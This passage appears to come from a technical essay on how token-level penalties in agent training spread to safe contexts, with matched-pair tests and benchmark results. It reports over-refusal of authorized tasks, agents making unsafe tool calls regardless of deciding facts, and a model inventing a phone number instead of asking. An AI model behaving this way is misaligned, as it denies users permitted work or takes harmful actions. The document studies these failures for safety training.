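Ren and Sutherland first demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits. When a small network learns that an image shows a 4, it also gives more probability to 4 for images of a 9, which look similar, while its predictions for dissimilar digits barely change. They then trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 questions with preferred answers. During training, the preferred answer to one question also became steadily more likely after a different question. This directly measures spread between contexts, though only for text that training encouraged. According to the formula, a penalty should spread in the same way, lowering probabilities instead of raising them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, and examines the first token of the reply.

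Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, measured how similar Llama-3-8B's hidden states, the equivalent of φ, were for preferred and rejected answers to the same prompts. On one dataset, over 99% of the inner products were positive. If the same holds across histories, a penalty will seldom make the safe use more likely as a side effect. They also show that, in training on several prompts at once, a preferred answer loses more probability when it is also the rejected answer to another prompt. Deleting the exports folder is such an answer, because it is right after a good copy and wrong after a failed one.

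*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* measures the effect of single updates. For each mathematics question, the experimenters sampled eight answers, updated a fresh copy of the model once with GRPO, and measured how much more likely the correct answers became. They then repeated the update without the penalties on wrong answers. On many questions, the likelihood of the correct answers rose several times as much without the penalties. A proof in the paper attributes this to inner products between the hidden states in right and wrong answers, weighted by how similar the model's prediction errors are. A score based on these products identified five of the ten worst-affected questions for one model and six of ten for another, compared with about two expected from random choice.

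*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the work closest to tool calls. It describes training agents to answer questions with a search engine. By step 140, about 60% of failed runs began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a successful run. GRPO penalized these searches anyway. The first search lost probability faster than the agent's next action did, the agent began to write nonsense, and training eventually collapsed.

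This is mainly a case of penalizing the wrong step. In both failed and successful runs, the first search follows only the question, so the penalty applies directly to a good action rather than spreading to it from another context. Using a mask to limit the penalty to the real error would fix that, but even a correctly placed penalty could still affect safe histories.

None of these studies tests whether a penalty on a dangerous tool argument spreads to other contexts. Such a test would penalize an argument only after unsafe histories and then measure its probability after safe ones. The evidence makes some spread likely, but its size in a real agent could be almost anywhere in the range shown in the table above.

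### Where the removed probability goes

The probabilities of all tokens at a position add up to 100%, so any probability a penalty takes from one token goes to others. Suppose the owner asks for more disk space, and only the 2023 folder has a verified copy. The agent has written a deletion call as far as `/srv/exports/202`, and the next token determines the year. The agent gives `4` a probability of 60%, `3` a probability of 30%, and `5` a probability of 10%. It deleted the 2025 folder in an earlier run, so the trainer penalizes `5`.

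With an advantage of −1, the push on the penalized token's logit is −(1 − p), and the push on every other token's logit is plus its own probability. The likeliest alternative therefore gets the largest boost. One step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, gives:

| Token | Folder | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `5` | 2025, unsafe and penalized | 10% | −0.9 | 3% |
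| `4` | 2024, unsafe | 60% | +0.6 | 71% |
| `3` | 2023, safe | 30% | +0.3 | 26% |

The penalty worked on `5`, but the agent now picks an unsafe folder 74% of the time, up from 70%.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that in a simple classifier, penalizing one option lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely alternative. Options that were already unlikely tend to become less likely too. The effect is strongest when the penalized option was itself unlikely, as a ruinous argument usually is. In their DPO experiments, almost every kind of answer they tracked lost probability, while the log-probability of the sequence of the model's top choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) links the effect in vision-language models to "easy negatives", where the loss is already small but the gradient from the rejected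 answer is still too large. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that negative gradients also occur in GRPO and in machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model.

The unlikelihood loss moves the logits in the same direction, but by p / (1 − p) times as much. When `5` has a probability of 10%, the step is one ninth as large. The loss barely moves the logits when the penalized token is rare, so it does little damage in other contexts.

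In a tool call, masking a token makes a bad replacement more likely. By the time the agent reaches the year in the path, it has already started a deletion call, and every plausible next token leads to a deletion. To check the copy or ask the owner, it would have had to choose differently at the tool name, several tokens earlier, where the mask doesn't apply. A preference pair can help if the preferred call is a check rather than a deletion with a different path.

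Another remedy is to penalize every unsafe folder that the agent might name. If the trainer applies the unlikelihood loss to `4` and `5` together, one step of size 1 raises the safe folder from 30% to 52%. It also raises `5` slightly, from 10% to 11%, because the strong push against `4` shifts more probability to `5` than the weak push against `5` removes. Once `4` has fallen far enough, `5` starts to fall too. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* that the unlikelihood loss can raise a token it is meant to suppress, and that it raises tokens that are neither correct nor penalized. When a trainer combines it with the ordinary loss at equal weight, the gradient that Welleck and colleagues derive raises these other tokens only while the penalized token has a probability above one half.

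Jiang and colleagues instead compare the correct token directly with the penalized ones. In text from GPT-2, 33.9% of four-token sequences were repeats after token-level unlikelihood training, compared with 0.8% after training with their method. But the model became much worse at predicting short passages of human text. Its perplexity on these, which is higher when predictions are worse, was 64.0, compared with 26.6 after unlikelihood training.

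Even training on a direct comparison between two answers can make an unwanted third answer more likely. A preference loss rewards only a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on one prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". With OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

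A preference loss on two tokens can change the logits of others because all tokens share a hidden state. Each token's logit is the inner product of its own vector with that hidden state. The loss acts directly on only two logits, but training changes them partly by moving the hidden state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Suppose the loss favors "No" over "Never", and the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". The difference, "No" minus "Never", is (0, 1). Moving the hidden state by that amount lowers the logit of "Never" by 1 and leaves "No" unchanged, which widens the gap as intended. But it also raises the logit of "Yes", the opposite answer, by 1.

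In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, with a similar drop on requests held out of training. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another and made compliance more likely. When they kept only the 5% of pairs whose two answers had the least similar hidden states, the refusal rate rose.

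In these experiments, a score based on hidden states predicted displacement, while the number of characters that differed between two answers did not. A trainer would have to compute that score to know which pairs of calls are risky, even for two deletion calls that differ in one digit.

### When penalties help

Squeezing helps when the model's top choice is correct. If the starting probabilities in the folder example are swapped, so that the safe `3` has 60% and the unsafe `4` has 30%, the same penalty on `5` raises the safe folder to 71% and cuts the total risk from 40% to 29%. Squeezing therefore helps an agent that is usually right but occasionally makes a terrible mistake, at least after histories like the penalized one.

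Experiments in mathematics support a limited role for penalties. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* reports that some correct answers gained less from an update when the penalties were switched off. After full training with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average score on five benchmarks was 41.14 with ordinary GRPO and 39.84 without penalties. Weakening only the penalties that did most harm to correct answers gave 41.94. These differences are small, and a single problem on AIME24, one of the five benchmarks, changes the score on that benchmark by 3.3 points. Without AIME24, the advantage of ordinary GRPO over training without penalties shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.8. The untrained model scored 19.10, so most of the improvement didn't depend on penalties.

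The search agents also did better when their trainers kept the penalties but limited the side effects. Deng and colleagues added a term that applies when an action's likelihood falls, and only to the tokens responsible. Training became stable, and average performance was 45.2% higher than with plain GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1% higher on a 7-billion-parameter one. Much of that gain probably comes from avoiding the collapse.

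Ren and Sutherland instead reduced squeezing by training the model on both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO, so that the later penalty would fall on text that was no longer unlikely. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. Applying this method to ruinous tool calls would mean first training the agent to make them, which seems too risky to recommend. A safer option is to penalize calls that the agent generates itself in a simulated environment, since it tends to assign these a higher probability than calls from someone else's dataset.

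However, the successes in mathematics are weak evidence about context-free avoidance. A wrong solution to one problem is seldom the right solution to another, so a model can stop producing it in every context with little harm to its performance. But the office agent will need to delete `/srv/exports/2025` again as soon as it has a good copy.

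## Measuring whether the model follows the deciding fact

The training loss doesn't show how far a penalty has spread, so a trainer has to test the agent after safe histories as well as unsafe ones. The most direct test uses matched pairs. For the exports folder, the tester takes a history that ends just before the deletion and makes two versions. In one, the tool output shows that all 900 files reached the archive and passed the check. In the other, it shows that the copy stopped after 412 files. Everything else stays the same, including the owner's request. The tester then runs the agent several times from each version and records how often it writes the deletion call.

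The tester should let each run continue for a few steps before deciding whether the agent made the call, because the agent may check the archive once more before deleting. After the failed copy, the tester should also count other harmful calls, because a penalty on one folder can push the agent towards another unsafe folder.

Another useful test is a control pair in which the changed fact sounds alarming but doesn't matter, such as a failed copy of a different folder. If the agent becomes just as reluctant to delete the exports, it is reacting to the word "failed" rather than to the state of the relevant copy.

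### Why a low rate of unsafe calls is not enough

Suppose two agents each delete the folder in 2% of runs after a failed copy. After a successful copy, the first deletes it in 95% of runs and the second in 3%. A test that uses only failed copies would score both agents the same, although the first has learned when to delete and the second has mostly stopped deleting.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) reports a milder version of this problem in long conversations. In its simulations, a model plays a user who works over many turns towards something the agent's policy forbids, such as sending a confidential report to an outsider. Some scenarios also have a "safe twin", which keeps the tools and the general task but removes whatever made the request unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the forbidden action slightly less often than Llama-3.3-70B (4% of adversarial runs, compared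 with 7%), but it also completed far fewer of the safe twins (74%, compared with 98%).

These results are preliminary, and some of the numbers are inconsistent. Llama reportedly completed 98% of the safe twins and needlessly refused 9%, although each run should have only one outcome. Such twins are also a flawed test for context-free avoidance. In one, the report goes to a colleague in finance instead of an outside recipient, so the argument itself changes. An agent that had only learned to avoid outside recipients would pass both versions. To catch that agent, the tester would have to keep the outside recipient and add a valid approval.

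### Discrimination and caution level

The two rates can be turned into two more useful numbers. The first step is to convert each rate p into log-odds, the scale of the raw scores in the toy model:

z = log(p / (1 − p))

With s for the safe history and u for the unsafe one,

discrimination = z(s) − z(u)

caution level = −(z(s) + z(u)) / 2

Discrimination measures how strongly the agent's choice depends on the deciding fact. The caution level measures how reluctant the agent is to make the call in general, and is zero when the agent is as likely to make the safe call as to avoid the unsafe one. Signal detection theory makes the same distinction, for example between a radiologist who finds more tumours because she reads scans better and one who finds more because she calls more scans suspicious.

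| Agent | Deletes after a good copy | Deletes after a failed copy | Discrimination | Caution level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the state of the copy | 95% | 2% | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| Follows it, but hesitates | 50% | 2% | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Avoids the folder everywhere | 3% | 2% | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Deletes regardless | 95% | 95% | 0 | −2.9 |

A good penalty would mainly raise discrimination, whereas the one in the toy model mainly raised the caution level.

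The plain difference between the two rates is easier to read, but it mixes the two quantities. Suppose an agent makes the call 82% of the time after safe histories and 18% after unsafe ones, a difference of 64 percentage points. If training lowers both log-odds by 3, the rates fall to about 18% and 1%, and the difference shrinks to 17 points, although discrimination hasn't changed. A tester who looked only at the difference would conclude that the agent had become much worse at telling the cases apart.

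Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, and near those limits a few runs can change them a lot. Averages over many pairs can also mislead. If an agent follows the fact perfectly in half of the pairs and always makes the call in the other half, its average call rates are 100% on safe histories and 50% on unsafe ones, although its rate on each unsafe history is either 0% or 100%. So a tester should keep the results for each pair and report both rates next to any summary.

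Sampling temperature also affects discrimination scores, because a temperature below 1 makes a model pick its likelier options more consistently. If a single token decides between two options, a temperature of 0.2 multiplies the log-odds by five and turns a 60% preference into an 88% one. Scores are therefore comparable only if they are measured at the same temperature, preferably the one the agent will run at.

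### Judging a call and choosing it

*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the published test closest to this procedure. The test has 300 matched pairs about software repositories, data transfers and access rights. Both versions in a pair have the same task, earlier observations and proposed tool call, and they differ in only one fact.

The pairs cover four kinds of fact, with 75 pairs for each. Authorization facts concern records, such as whether a delivery ledger lists the recipient. Constraint facts are explicit rules that permit or forbid the operation. Effect facts describe what the action would do, such as whether a data file holds individual medical fields or only regional totals. Scope and consent facts concern the agreed purpose or audience, such as whether data approved for internal analysis may also go to an outside recipient.

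Each model was tested on each pair in three ways. As a judge, it answered ALLOW or BLOCK. At a checkpoint, it acted as the agent but could only write the proposed call or stop. In the open version, the agent could also take another action. Sensitivity is how many percentage points BLOCK verdicts rose for the judge, or proposed calls fell for the agent, when the fact changed.

| Model | Sensitivity as judge | At the checkpoint | In the open version | Open: makes the safe call | Open: makes the unsafe call |
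|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 | 99.7% | 59.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 100.0% | 62.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 | 94.4% | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 | 100.0% | 89.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 | 100.0% | 98.3% |

Sensitivity ranged from 52.8 to 73.2 points when the models judged the call, but only from 1.7 to 42.0 when they chose an action. GLM had the largest drop. As a judge, it blocked 59.4% of the unsafe calls and 0.6% of the safe ones, so it often recognized the danger. As an agent, it made every safe call and 98.3% of the unsafe ones, so it failed by acting almost regardless of the deciding fact, not by avoiding calls.

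GLM also shows why log-odds need to be reported with the raw rates. Its discrimination is technically infinite because its safe rate is 100%. If one of the 900 safe trials had gone the other way, its discrimination would be about 2.7, which seems respectable even though the model makes nearly every unsafe call.

None of the six models shows anything like context-free avoidance. Five made the safe call at least 99.7% of the time, and Gemma did so 94.4% of the time. The pairs are therefore a useful starting point for a trainer, because these rates could fall a long way if a penalty caused avoidance.

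Sensitivity depends as much on the kind of fact as on the model. In the open version, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax responded strongly to explicit rules, with sensitivities between 73.8 and 79.6 points. For effects, those three scored only 28.4 to 40.0, and Gemma, DeepSeek and GLM scored 3.1 or less. A penalized agent could therefore respect a written payment limit but ignore a report that the copy failed, and a test of the limit alone would miss this. A model's verdicts as a judge also can't show which facts will influence its actions. Across the 24 combinations of model and kind of fact, the rank correlation between sensitivity as a judge and sensitivity in the open version was only 0.47.

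Small changes in the format also changed the results. Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment that varied the framing and the available actions separately. Some prompts told the model that its response was only a recorded decision, that no tool would run and that there would be no further turn. This framing raised sensitivity in all six models, by between 8.4 and 29.3 points. Changing the available actions had mixed effects. Without that framing, letting DeepSeek take other actions cut its sensitivity from 42.1 to 9.7 points, although it never took one. The same change raised Mistral's from 19.9 to 38.2. So a trainer should test in the format the agent will work in, without announcing that a decision is being tested.

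Two annotators checked 120 of the pairs, and both approved 87.5% on all five criteria. Most of the remaining doubt was about whether the unsafe version broke a rule. Unclear pairs could lower every score, but they don't explain the drop in scores from judging to acting, because the models saw the same pairs in both roles.

A more serious limitation for testing a penalty is that the prompt contains the complete call, so the model only has to copy it. An agent that would never write the deletion on its own might still copy it, so this setup could miss some avoidance. The setup also records only the first response. In the simulations by Asif and colleagues, GPT-4o carried out the forbidden action in 5% of runs after one turn and in 22% over the full conversation. The user's persistence probably explains much of that increase, but the result shows that a model's first action can look better than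 its eventual behaviour.

### When the authorized task sounds worse

An agent can also seem to follow the deciding fact when it is really reacting to suspicious language. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 families of four tasks, varying how risky a task sounds separately from whether the agent is allowed to do it. In each family, one task is plainly harmless, one is plainly harmful, one sounds risky but is authorized, and one sounds routine but isn't authorized.

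In one family, all four tasks involve a $50,000 invoice from the same vendor. The risky-sounding but authorized version asks the agent to "inject" a "fabricated" invoice into a log for a simulation, inside a quarantined sandbox. The routine-sounding but unauthorized version asks the agent to help with an upcoming audit by entering an "adjusted amount" and uploading the result to the company's real financial system. An agent that goes by the wording alone would get both wrong.

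DeepSeek V4 Flash did this in another family. It refused to publish a flattering notice about a student because the request used the word "penetrating" about the school bulletin system. It then wrote and posted a notice that mocked the same student with cultural stereotypes, because the request described this as a creative writing exercise.

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models and three complete agent programs such as Codex. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the routine-looking unauthorized actions but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking authorized tasks. This is clearly too cautious for many users, but it isn't context-free avoidance in the strict sense, because GPT-5.5 completed a far larger share of the authorized tasks than of the unauthorized ones.

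A rough calculation, not from the paper, separates discrimination from caution level in these results. It uses the completion rate on authorized tasks as p(s) and the share of unauthorized actions that weren't blocked as p(u), which assumes that every unblocked action was executed.

| Model | Authorized tasks completed | Unauthorized actions blocked | Discrimination | Caution level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
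| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B "Uncensored" | 90.2% | 66.4% | 2.9 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.0% | 82.2% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% | −1.7 | 2.2 |

The two Qwen models are the most interesting comparison because one is a variant of the other. For the original, the log-odds are −0.53 for authorized tasks and −3.62 for unauthorized ones, a gap of about 3.1. For the "Uncensored" variant, they are 2.22 and −0.68, a gap of about 2.9. With about 1,000 tasks of each kind, the 0.2 difference between the gaps is well within sampling error, but the caution level fell by 2.8. The modification seems to have made the model much less cautious without much changing how well it distinguishes authorized tasks from unauthorized ones.

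The variant let through about a third of the unauthorized actions, compared with 2.6% for the original. But it also got both tasks right in more families. Its two rates imply at least 57% of families, while the original can't have exceeded 37%. The share of pairs with both answers right therefore isn't a clean measure of discrimination either, because it also depends on the caution level.

The Qwen calculation is weak evidence, partly because its two rates come from different automated judges, one scoring helpfulness and the other scoring the risk of the executed tool calls. Each judge used a scale from 0 to 3 with a pass mark of 2, and a failing safety score doesn't always mean that the agent carried out the whole forbidden task. Helpfulness is also hard to score. When several people rated the same runs, they gave identical helpfulness scores 49.6% of the time, compared with 91.5% for risk.

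Discrimination also depends on competence. An incapable model fails at authorized tasks, but it looks safe because it fails at unauthorized ones too. SmolLM3-3B's discrimination of −1.7 could suggest a bias toward unauthorized tasks, but the model passed the helpfulness test on only 2.6% of all tasks. The plainly harmless tasks could control for competence, but the main results table includes them only in an overall average. The method used to make the "uncensored" variant is also unknown, so it may have changed more than how readily the model acts.

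The pairs also differ in more than one fact. The authorized task sounds worse than the unauthorized one, which probably makes the models look worse at telling the tasks apart than they would with equal wording. Some refusals seem defensible, because a user who asks an agent to "penetrate" a system has given it a reason to hesitate, even if the intended task is harmless.

Yang and colleagues, who also trained a module that corrects an agent's reasoning as it works, conclude that current safety mechanisms behave largely like a "global caution control". The Qwen pair's results fit this description, but the wider results don't. Kimi K3 both completed more authorized tasks and blocked more unauthorized actions than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which a difference in caution alone can't produce.

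A model's measured caution level also depends heavily on the test. In SameFact, Qwen3.8-27B made every safe call and 58% of the unsafe ones, so it looks reckless. In AGENTBOUNDARY, the same model completed barely a third of the authorized tasks, so it looks overcautious. This is probably because SameFact offers a ready-made call in neutral language, while AGENTBOUNDARY uses alarming requests, about half of them related to cybercrime. A trainer therefore can't assume that a caution level from a published benchmark applies to deletions and payments.

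Neither benchmark isolates the effect of token-level penalties. Both compare finished models that differ in many ways, and neither paper reports whether any of those models was trained with such a penalty. To measure that effect, a trainer would have to run the same pairs on two copies of one model that differ only in whether they were trained with the penalty.

### How many pairs a test needs

The number of pairs depends on what the trainer wants to show. On the unsafe side, the goal is usually a very low rate, and the best possible result is zero unsafe calls. Suppose the true rate is r and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no unsafe call in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

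r = 3 / n

After zero failures in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n, an approximation that works well for n above 30. If the agent never deletes the folder in 100 trials with a failed copy, the true deletion rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 trials without a deletion, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

The trials have to be independent, and repeated runs from the same history are not. Ten runs from each of 30 histories provide less evidence than 300 runs from different histories, because an agent that handles a history correctly once will probably do so again.

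The repeated runs by Asif and colleagues show how strong this effect can be. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the forbidden action in 3% of test configurations when each ran once, and at least once in 11% when each ran ten times. If every run had carried the same independent 3% risk, about 26% of configurations would have had a failure in ten runs, so the failures were evidently concentrated in a few configurations. Repeats still help find these configurations, since a single run would have missed most of them, but new histories add more information about the overall rate.

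Histories written from the same template may not be independent either. Chen and colleagues use the pair, not the individual run, as their unit of analysis, and also check their conclusions by resampling the 43 template families behind their 300 pairs. Suppose an agent made no unsafe calls in a test of that size, with three runs per pair. Treating all 900 runs as independent would give an upper bound of 0.3% on its rate of unsafe calls, and treating only the pairs as independent would give 1%. If all the pairs in a family always had the same outcome, there would be only 43 independent observations, and the bound would be 7%.

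The same rule helps when a statistical method gives too narrow an interval. For GLM and effect facts, the published interval for sensitivity in the open version runs from 0.0 to 0.0. It comes from resampling the 75 pairs, and since GLM made the call every time in all of them, every resample gave the same result. By the rule, GLM could still respond to the fact in up to about 4% of such cases.

On safe histories, the trainer is looking for a drop in correct deletions. Suppose the original agent makes 95% of the correct deletions and the trainer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level. If the two agents are tested on separate histories, this takes about 140 safe histories per agent. Detecting a fall to 90% takes about 430 per agent. Testing both agents on the same histories normally reduces these numbers, because differences in difficulty between histories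 then affect both agents equally.

If the trainer wants a separate answer for each kind of fact, these numbers apply to each kind. With 75 pairs, Chen and colleagues estimate Gemma's sensitivity to authorization in the open version at 5.3 points, with an interval from −5.8 to 16.9, which is too wide to show whether authorization had any effect. A few hundred pairs for each kind would be a reasonable minimum for the office agent, so a program will have to generate most of them and people will have to check a sample.

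A trainer with access to the model's weights can avoid many runs by computing the probability of the call from the probabilities of its tokens. A single calculation reveals a rate of one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 clean runs to rule out by sampling. If the agent reasons before it acts, the trainer has to sample many pieces of reasoning and average the probability of the call over them, which can still miss rare reasoning that leads to a disaster. The same deletion can also be written in several ways, such as a path with or without a final slash, so the trainer should add up the probabilities of all the forms that would delete the folder.

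## Training on matched safe and unsafe contexts

Matched pairs can train an agent as well as test it. Paired training penalizes deleting the folder after a failed copy and adds a loss term for the history in which the copy succeeded, so an agent can no longer reach the lowest loss by never deleting the folder.

### Building a pair

The trainer takes a run in which the agent made the ruinous call and cuts the history before the agent commits to it, which gives the unsafe history, u. The trainer then changes the deciding fact, as in the matched tests, to get the safe history, s. Other lines may have to change to match. For example, if the agent listed the archive after copying, the listing must also show a complete copy.

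Rerunning the task in a simulated environment keeps such details consistent. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes a suitable method, which resets the environment and the visible text to the same point before each candidate call, lets the agent finish the task, and checks the result with a program. This produced 1,150 preference pairs, which compare different calls made after the same history. The method could also be used to run the same call after two different histories and label both cases.

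If x is the dangerous token, the loss for a pair is

L = −log(1 − π(x | u)) + λ × S

where S is the term for the safe history and λ is its weight. Both halves should go into the same batch, so that their effects on whatever the two histories share can offset each other.

If the agent reasons before it acts, the trainer has to decide whether to cut the history before or after the reasoning. Suppose the agent overlooked the failure and wrote "the copy is complete". Cutting after that sentence trains the model to contradict its own reasoning when it writes the path. Cutting before the reasoning avoids this, but the probability of the path then depends on reasoning the model hasn't written yet, so the trainer has to sample that reasoning.

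Correct reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct call either. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on requests that lacked a required value, such as a phone number. The model noted in its reasoning that the value was missing in 95% of its responses, but asked for the value in only 65%. In one run it concluded that it should ask the user, then called the tool with an invented number. Training therefore has to cover both the reasoning and the call.

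The training histories should also resemble those the agent will see in use. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports that its first preference pairs had a bare system prompt, while the deployed agent had a longer one with planning advice. The agent's reward got worse, and the second version included the longer prompt in the training data.

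### What to do after the safe history

The simplest choice is to raise the probability of the safe call:

S = −log π(x | s)

Training towards deletion in safe contexts is suited to an agent that already avoids the folder, because it can reverse avoidance caused by earlier training. It needs histories in which deleting is clearly the right action, not merely allowed. It can also make the agent too willing to delete, because its effect spreads between similar histories, just as a penalty's does.

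The trainer could instead hold the model near its original behaviour with a KL penalty, which measures how far the probabilities of all tokens have moved from those of a frozen copy:

S = Σ π₀(v | s) × log [π₀(v | s) / π(v | s)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, so it also limits where removed probability can go, such as to another unsafe folder. A KL term doesn't need anyone to decide which call is best, so it can cover thousands of ordinary histories with little effort. However, it preserves whatever the original model did, so if that model made only half of the correct deletions, the trained one will too.

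A preference loss replaces both halves with comparisons. After the successful copy, the deletion is the preferred call and another check of the archive is the rejected one. After the failed copy, the order is reversed. If the model only comes to favour checking, it does better on one comparison and worse on the other, so a change in general caution doesn't lower the loss. However, both calls can still lose probability to a third call. Razin and colleagues' findings suggest that this risk is higher here, because each call is preferred after one history and rejected after the other. A trainer should therefore monitor the probability of each call as well as the gap between them.

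A KL term seems the best default for an agent that already makes most of its safe calls. Raising the probability of the safe call makes more sense once the agent has started avoiding it, and a preference loss when the trainer knows what the agent should do instead of the dangerous call.

### Why similar histories slow the learning

The toy model shows what the safe half costs. As before, the two histories have features with a cosine c of 0.9 and both logits start at 0. If the unsafe logit must change by d(u) and the safe one by d(s), the shortest change in the weights that does both has length

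√[(d(u)² − 2c × d(u) × d(s) + d(s)²) / (1 − c²)]

| Treatment of the safe logit | Unsafe logit | Safe logit | Discrimination | Length of weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (penalty alone) | −4 | −3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Held at its starting value | −4 | 0 | 4 | 9.2 |
| Raised | −4 | +4 | 8 | 17.9 |

Separating the safe context from the unsafe one takes a large weight change because their feature vectors are nearly parallel. A change of length 1 along the vectors' common direction moves both logits by 0.97, while one along their difference moves the logits apart by only 0.45. At a cosine of 0.99, keeping the safe logit fixed takes a change of length 28, and raising it takes 57. Longer changes are also more likely to disturb the model's behavior after unrelated histories.

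Gradient descent is slow for the same reason. When the trainer penalizes the unsafe call and raises the safe one with equal weight, the two updates cancel along the common direction. Each step then moves the unsafe logit 1 − c times as far as the penalty alone would, so reaching −4 takes ten times as many steps when c is 0.9 and a hundred times as many when c is 0.99.

Training with a KL term of equal weight takes roughly six times as many steps as training with the penalty alone. The KL term has no effect at first because the probabilities haven't changed yet, so the penalty lowers both logits. The probability of the safe call falls from 50% to about 30%, then recovers to 48% by the time the unsafe logit reaches −4. Training that raises the probability of the safe call can cause a similar dip. If an agent starts by deleting the folder 95% of the time after either history, its rate of correct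 deletions falls to about 61% before it recovers. Stopping training at that point leaves an agent that is more cautious but only slightly better at telling the two histories apart.

A preference loss avoids the dip in this model because it initially pushes the two logits equally in opposite directions, whatever the initial probabilities are. But it does not change the caution level. For the agent that deletes 95% of the time, lowering the unsafe logit to −4 would raise the safe one to +10 and require the weights to change by about 31, so training such an agent also requires a plain penalty.

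Making the safe and unsafe histories differ more at the moment of the call should speed up learning. For instance, the agent could check the archive immediately before each deletion, so that the fact that determines whether the deletion is safe appears next to the path instead of forty messages earlier.

### An early test with negated sentences

The closest direct test of paired unlikelihood training predates tool-calling agents. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) used BERT, a 2018 model that fills in a hidden word. BERT largely ignored negation. For example, it gave "Apple" a probability of about 17% in both "iOS is developed by ___" and "iOS is not developed by ___".

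Each training example contained two sentences. The first was an ordinary sentence from Wikipedia that served as grounding, such as "Humans have a rational soul". In one set of examples, the second sentence negated the first, as in "Humans do not have a rational ___", and the unlikelihood loss penalized "soul". In a matching set, the second sentence repeated the first, so "soul" was correct, and a KL term kept the model close to its original prediction. The contexts in which "soul" was penalized and those in which it was correct differed only in the negation.

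Hosseini and colleagues then tested BERT on facts it had not trained on, in sentences that other researchers had negated by hand. On T-REx, a set of facts covering 41 relations from Wikidata, the figures were:

| Model | Gives the true answer to a negated query (an error) | Correct on ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, untrained | 21.42% | 29.10% |
| KL term alone | 21.77% | 29.28% |
| Unlikelihood and KL, with the grounding sentence | 11.86% | 29.25% |
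| Unlikelihood and KL, without the grounding sentence | 21.54% | 29.54% |

Training with the grounding sentence nearly halved the error and left ordinary accuracy unchanged. In the iOS example, the probability of "Apple" stayed at about 17% in the ordinary sentence and fell to about 4.5% in the negated one.

Without the grounding sentence, the error barely changed. Accuracy on ordinary queries was as good as before, so this version didn't show the context-free avoidance one might expect. According to a footnote in the paper, it also did poorly on ordinary queries, but the paper's own figures don't support that. The comparison therefore shows only that the penalty brought no benefit without its context, not that it did harm. The KL term was still present and may have prevented harm. No version used the penalty without the KL term, which is the comparison a trainer would most want to see.

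The result also failed to carry over to the larger model, BERT-large, which started with an error of 22.97%. Training at the same learning rate raised the error to 23.49%, and training at five times that rate raised it to 24.05%. Ten times the original rate reduced the error to 20.86%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 30.76% to 28.41%, so the model may simply have become worse at recalling answers. Hosseini and colleagues had to use smaller batches for BERT-large and suggest better settings might help.

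The gain may not survive later training either. When the researchers taught the improved BERT-base to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its advantage on negated examples was 9 points after training on a small dataset, but only 1.8 and 0.3 points after training on two large ones. They suspect that the longer training erased what the model had learned about negation.

### A penalty that depends on a program's state

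For some facts, a program can decide after every token which next tokens are wrong. In *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, Zhang (2026) built a penalty this way for a model that translates English sentences into a formal notation for their meaning. In this notation, `Patient +1` points to a concept that the model has yet to write, so ending the output is an error until that concept appears, after which it can be correct.

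An automaton, which is a program that updates a record of its state after each token, keeps track of such open references. At every position in a correct training example, it examines the 32 tokens that the model considers most likely and marks those it would reject. Let m be their combined probability. The added loss is

−log(1 − m)

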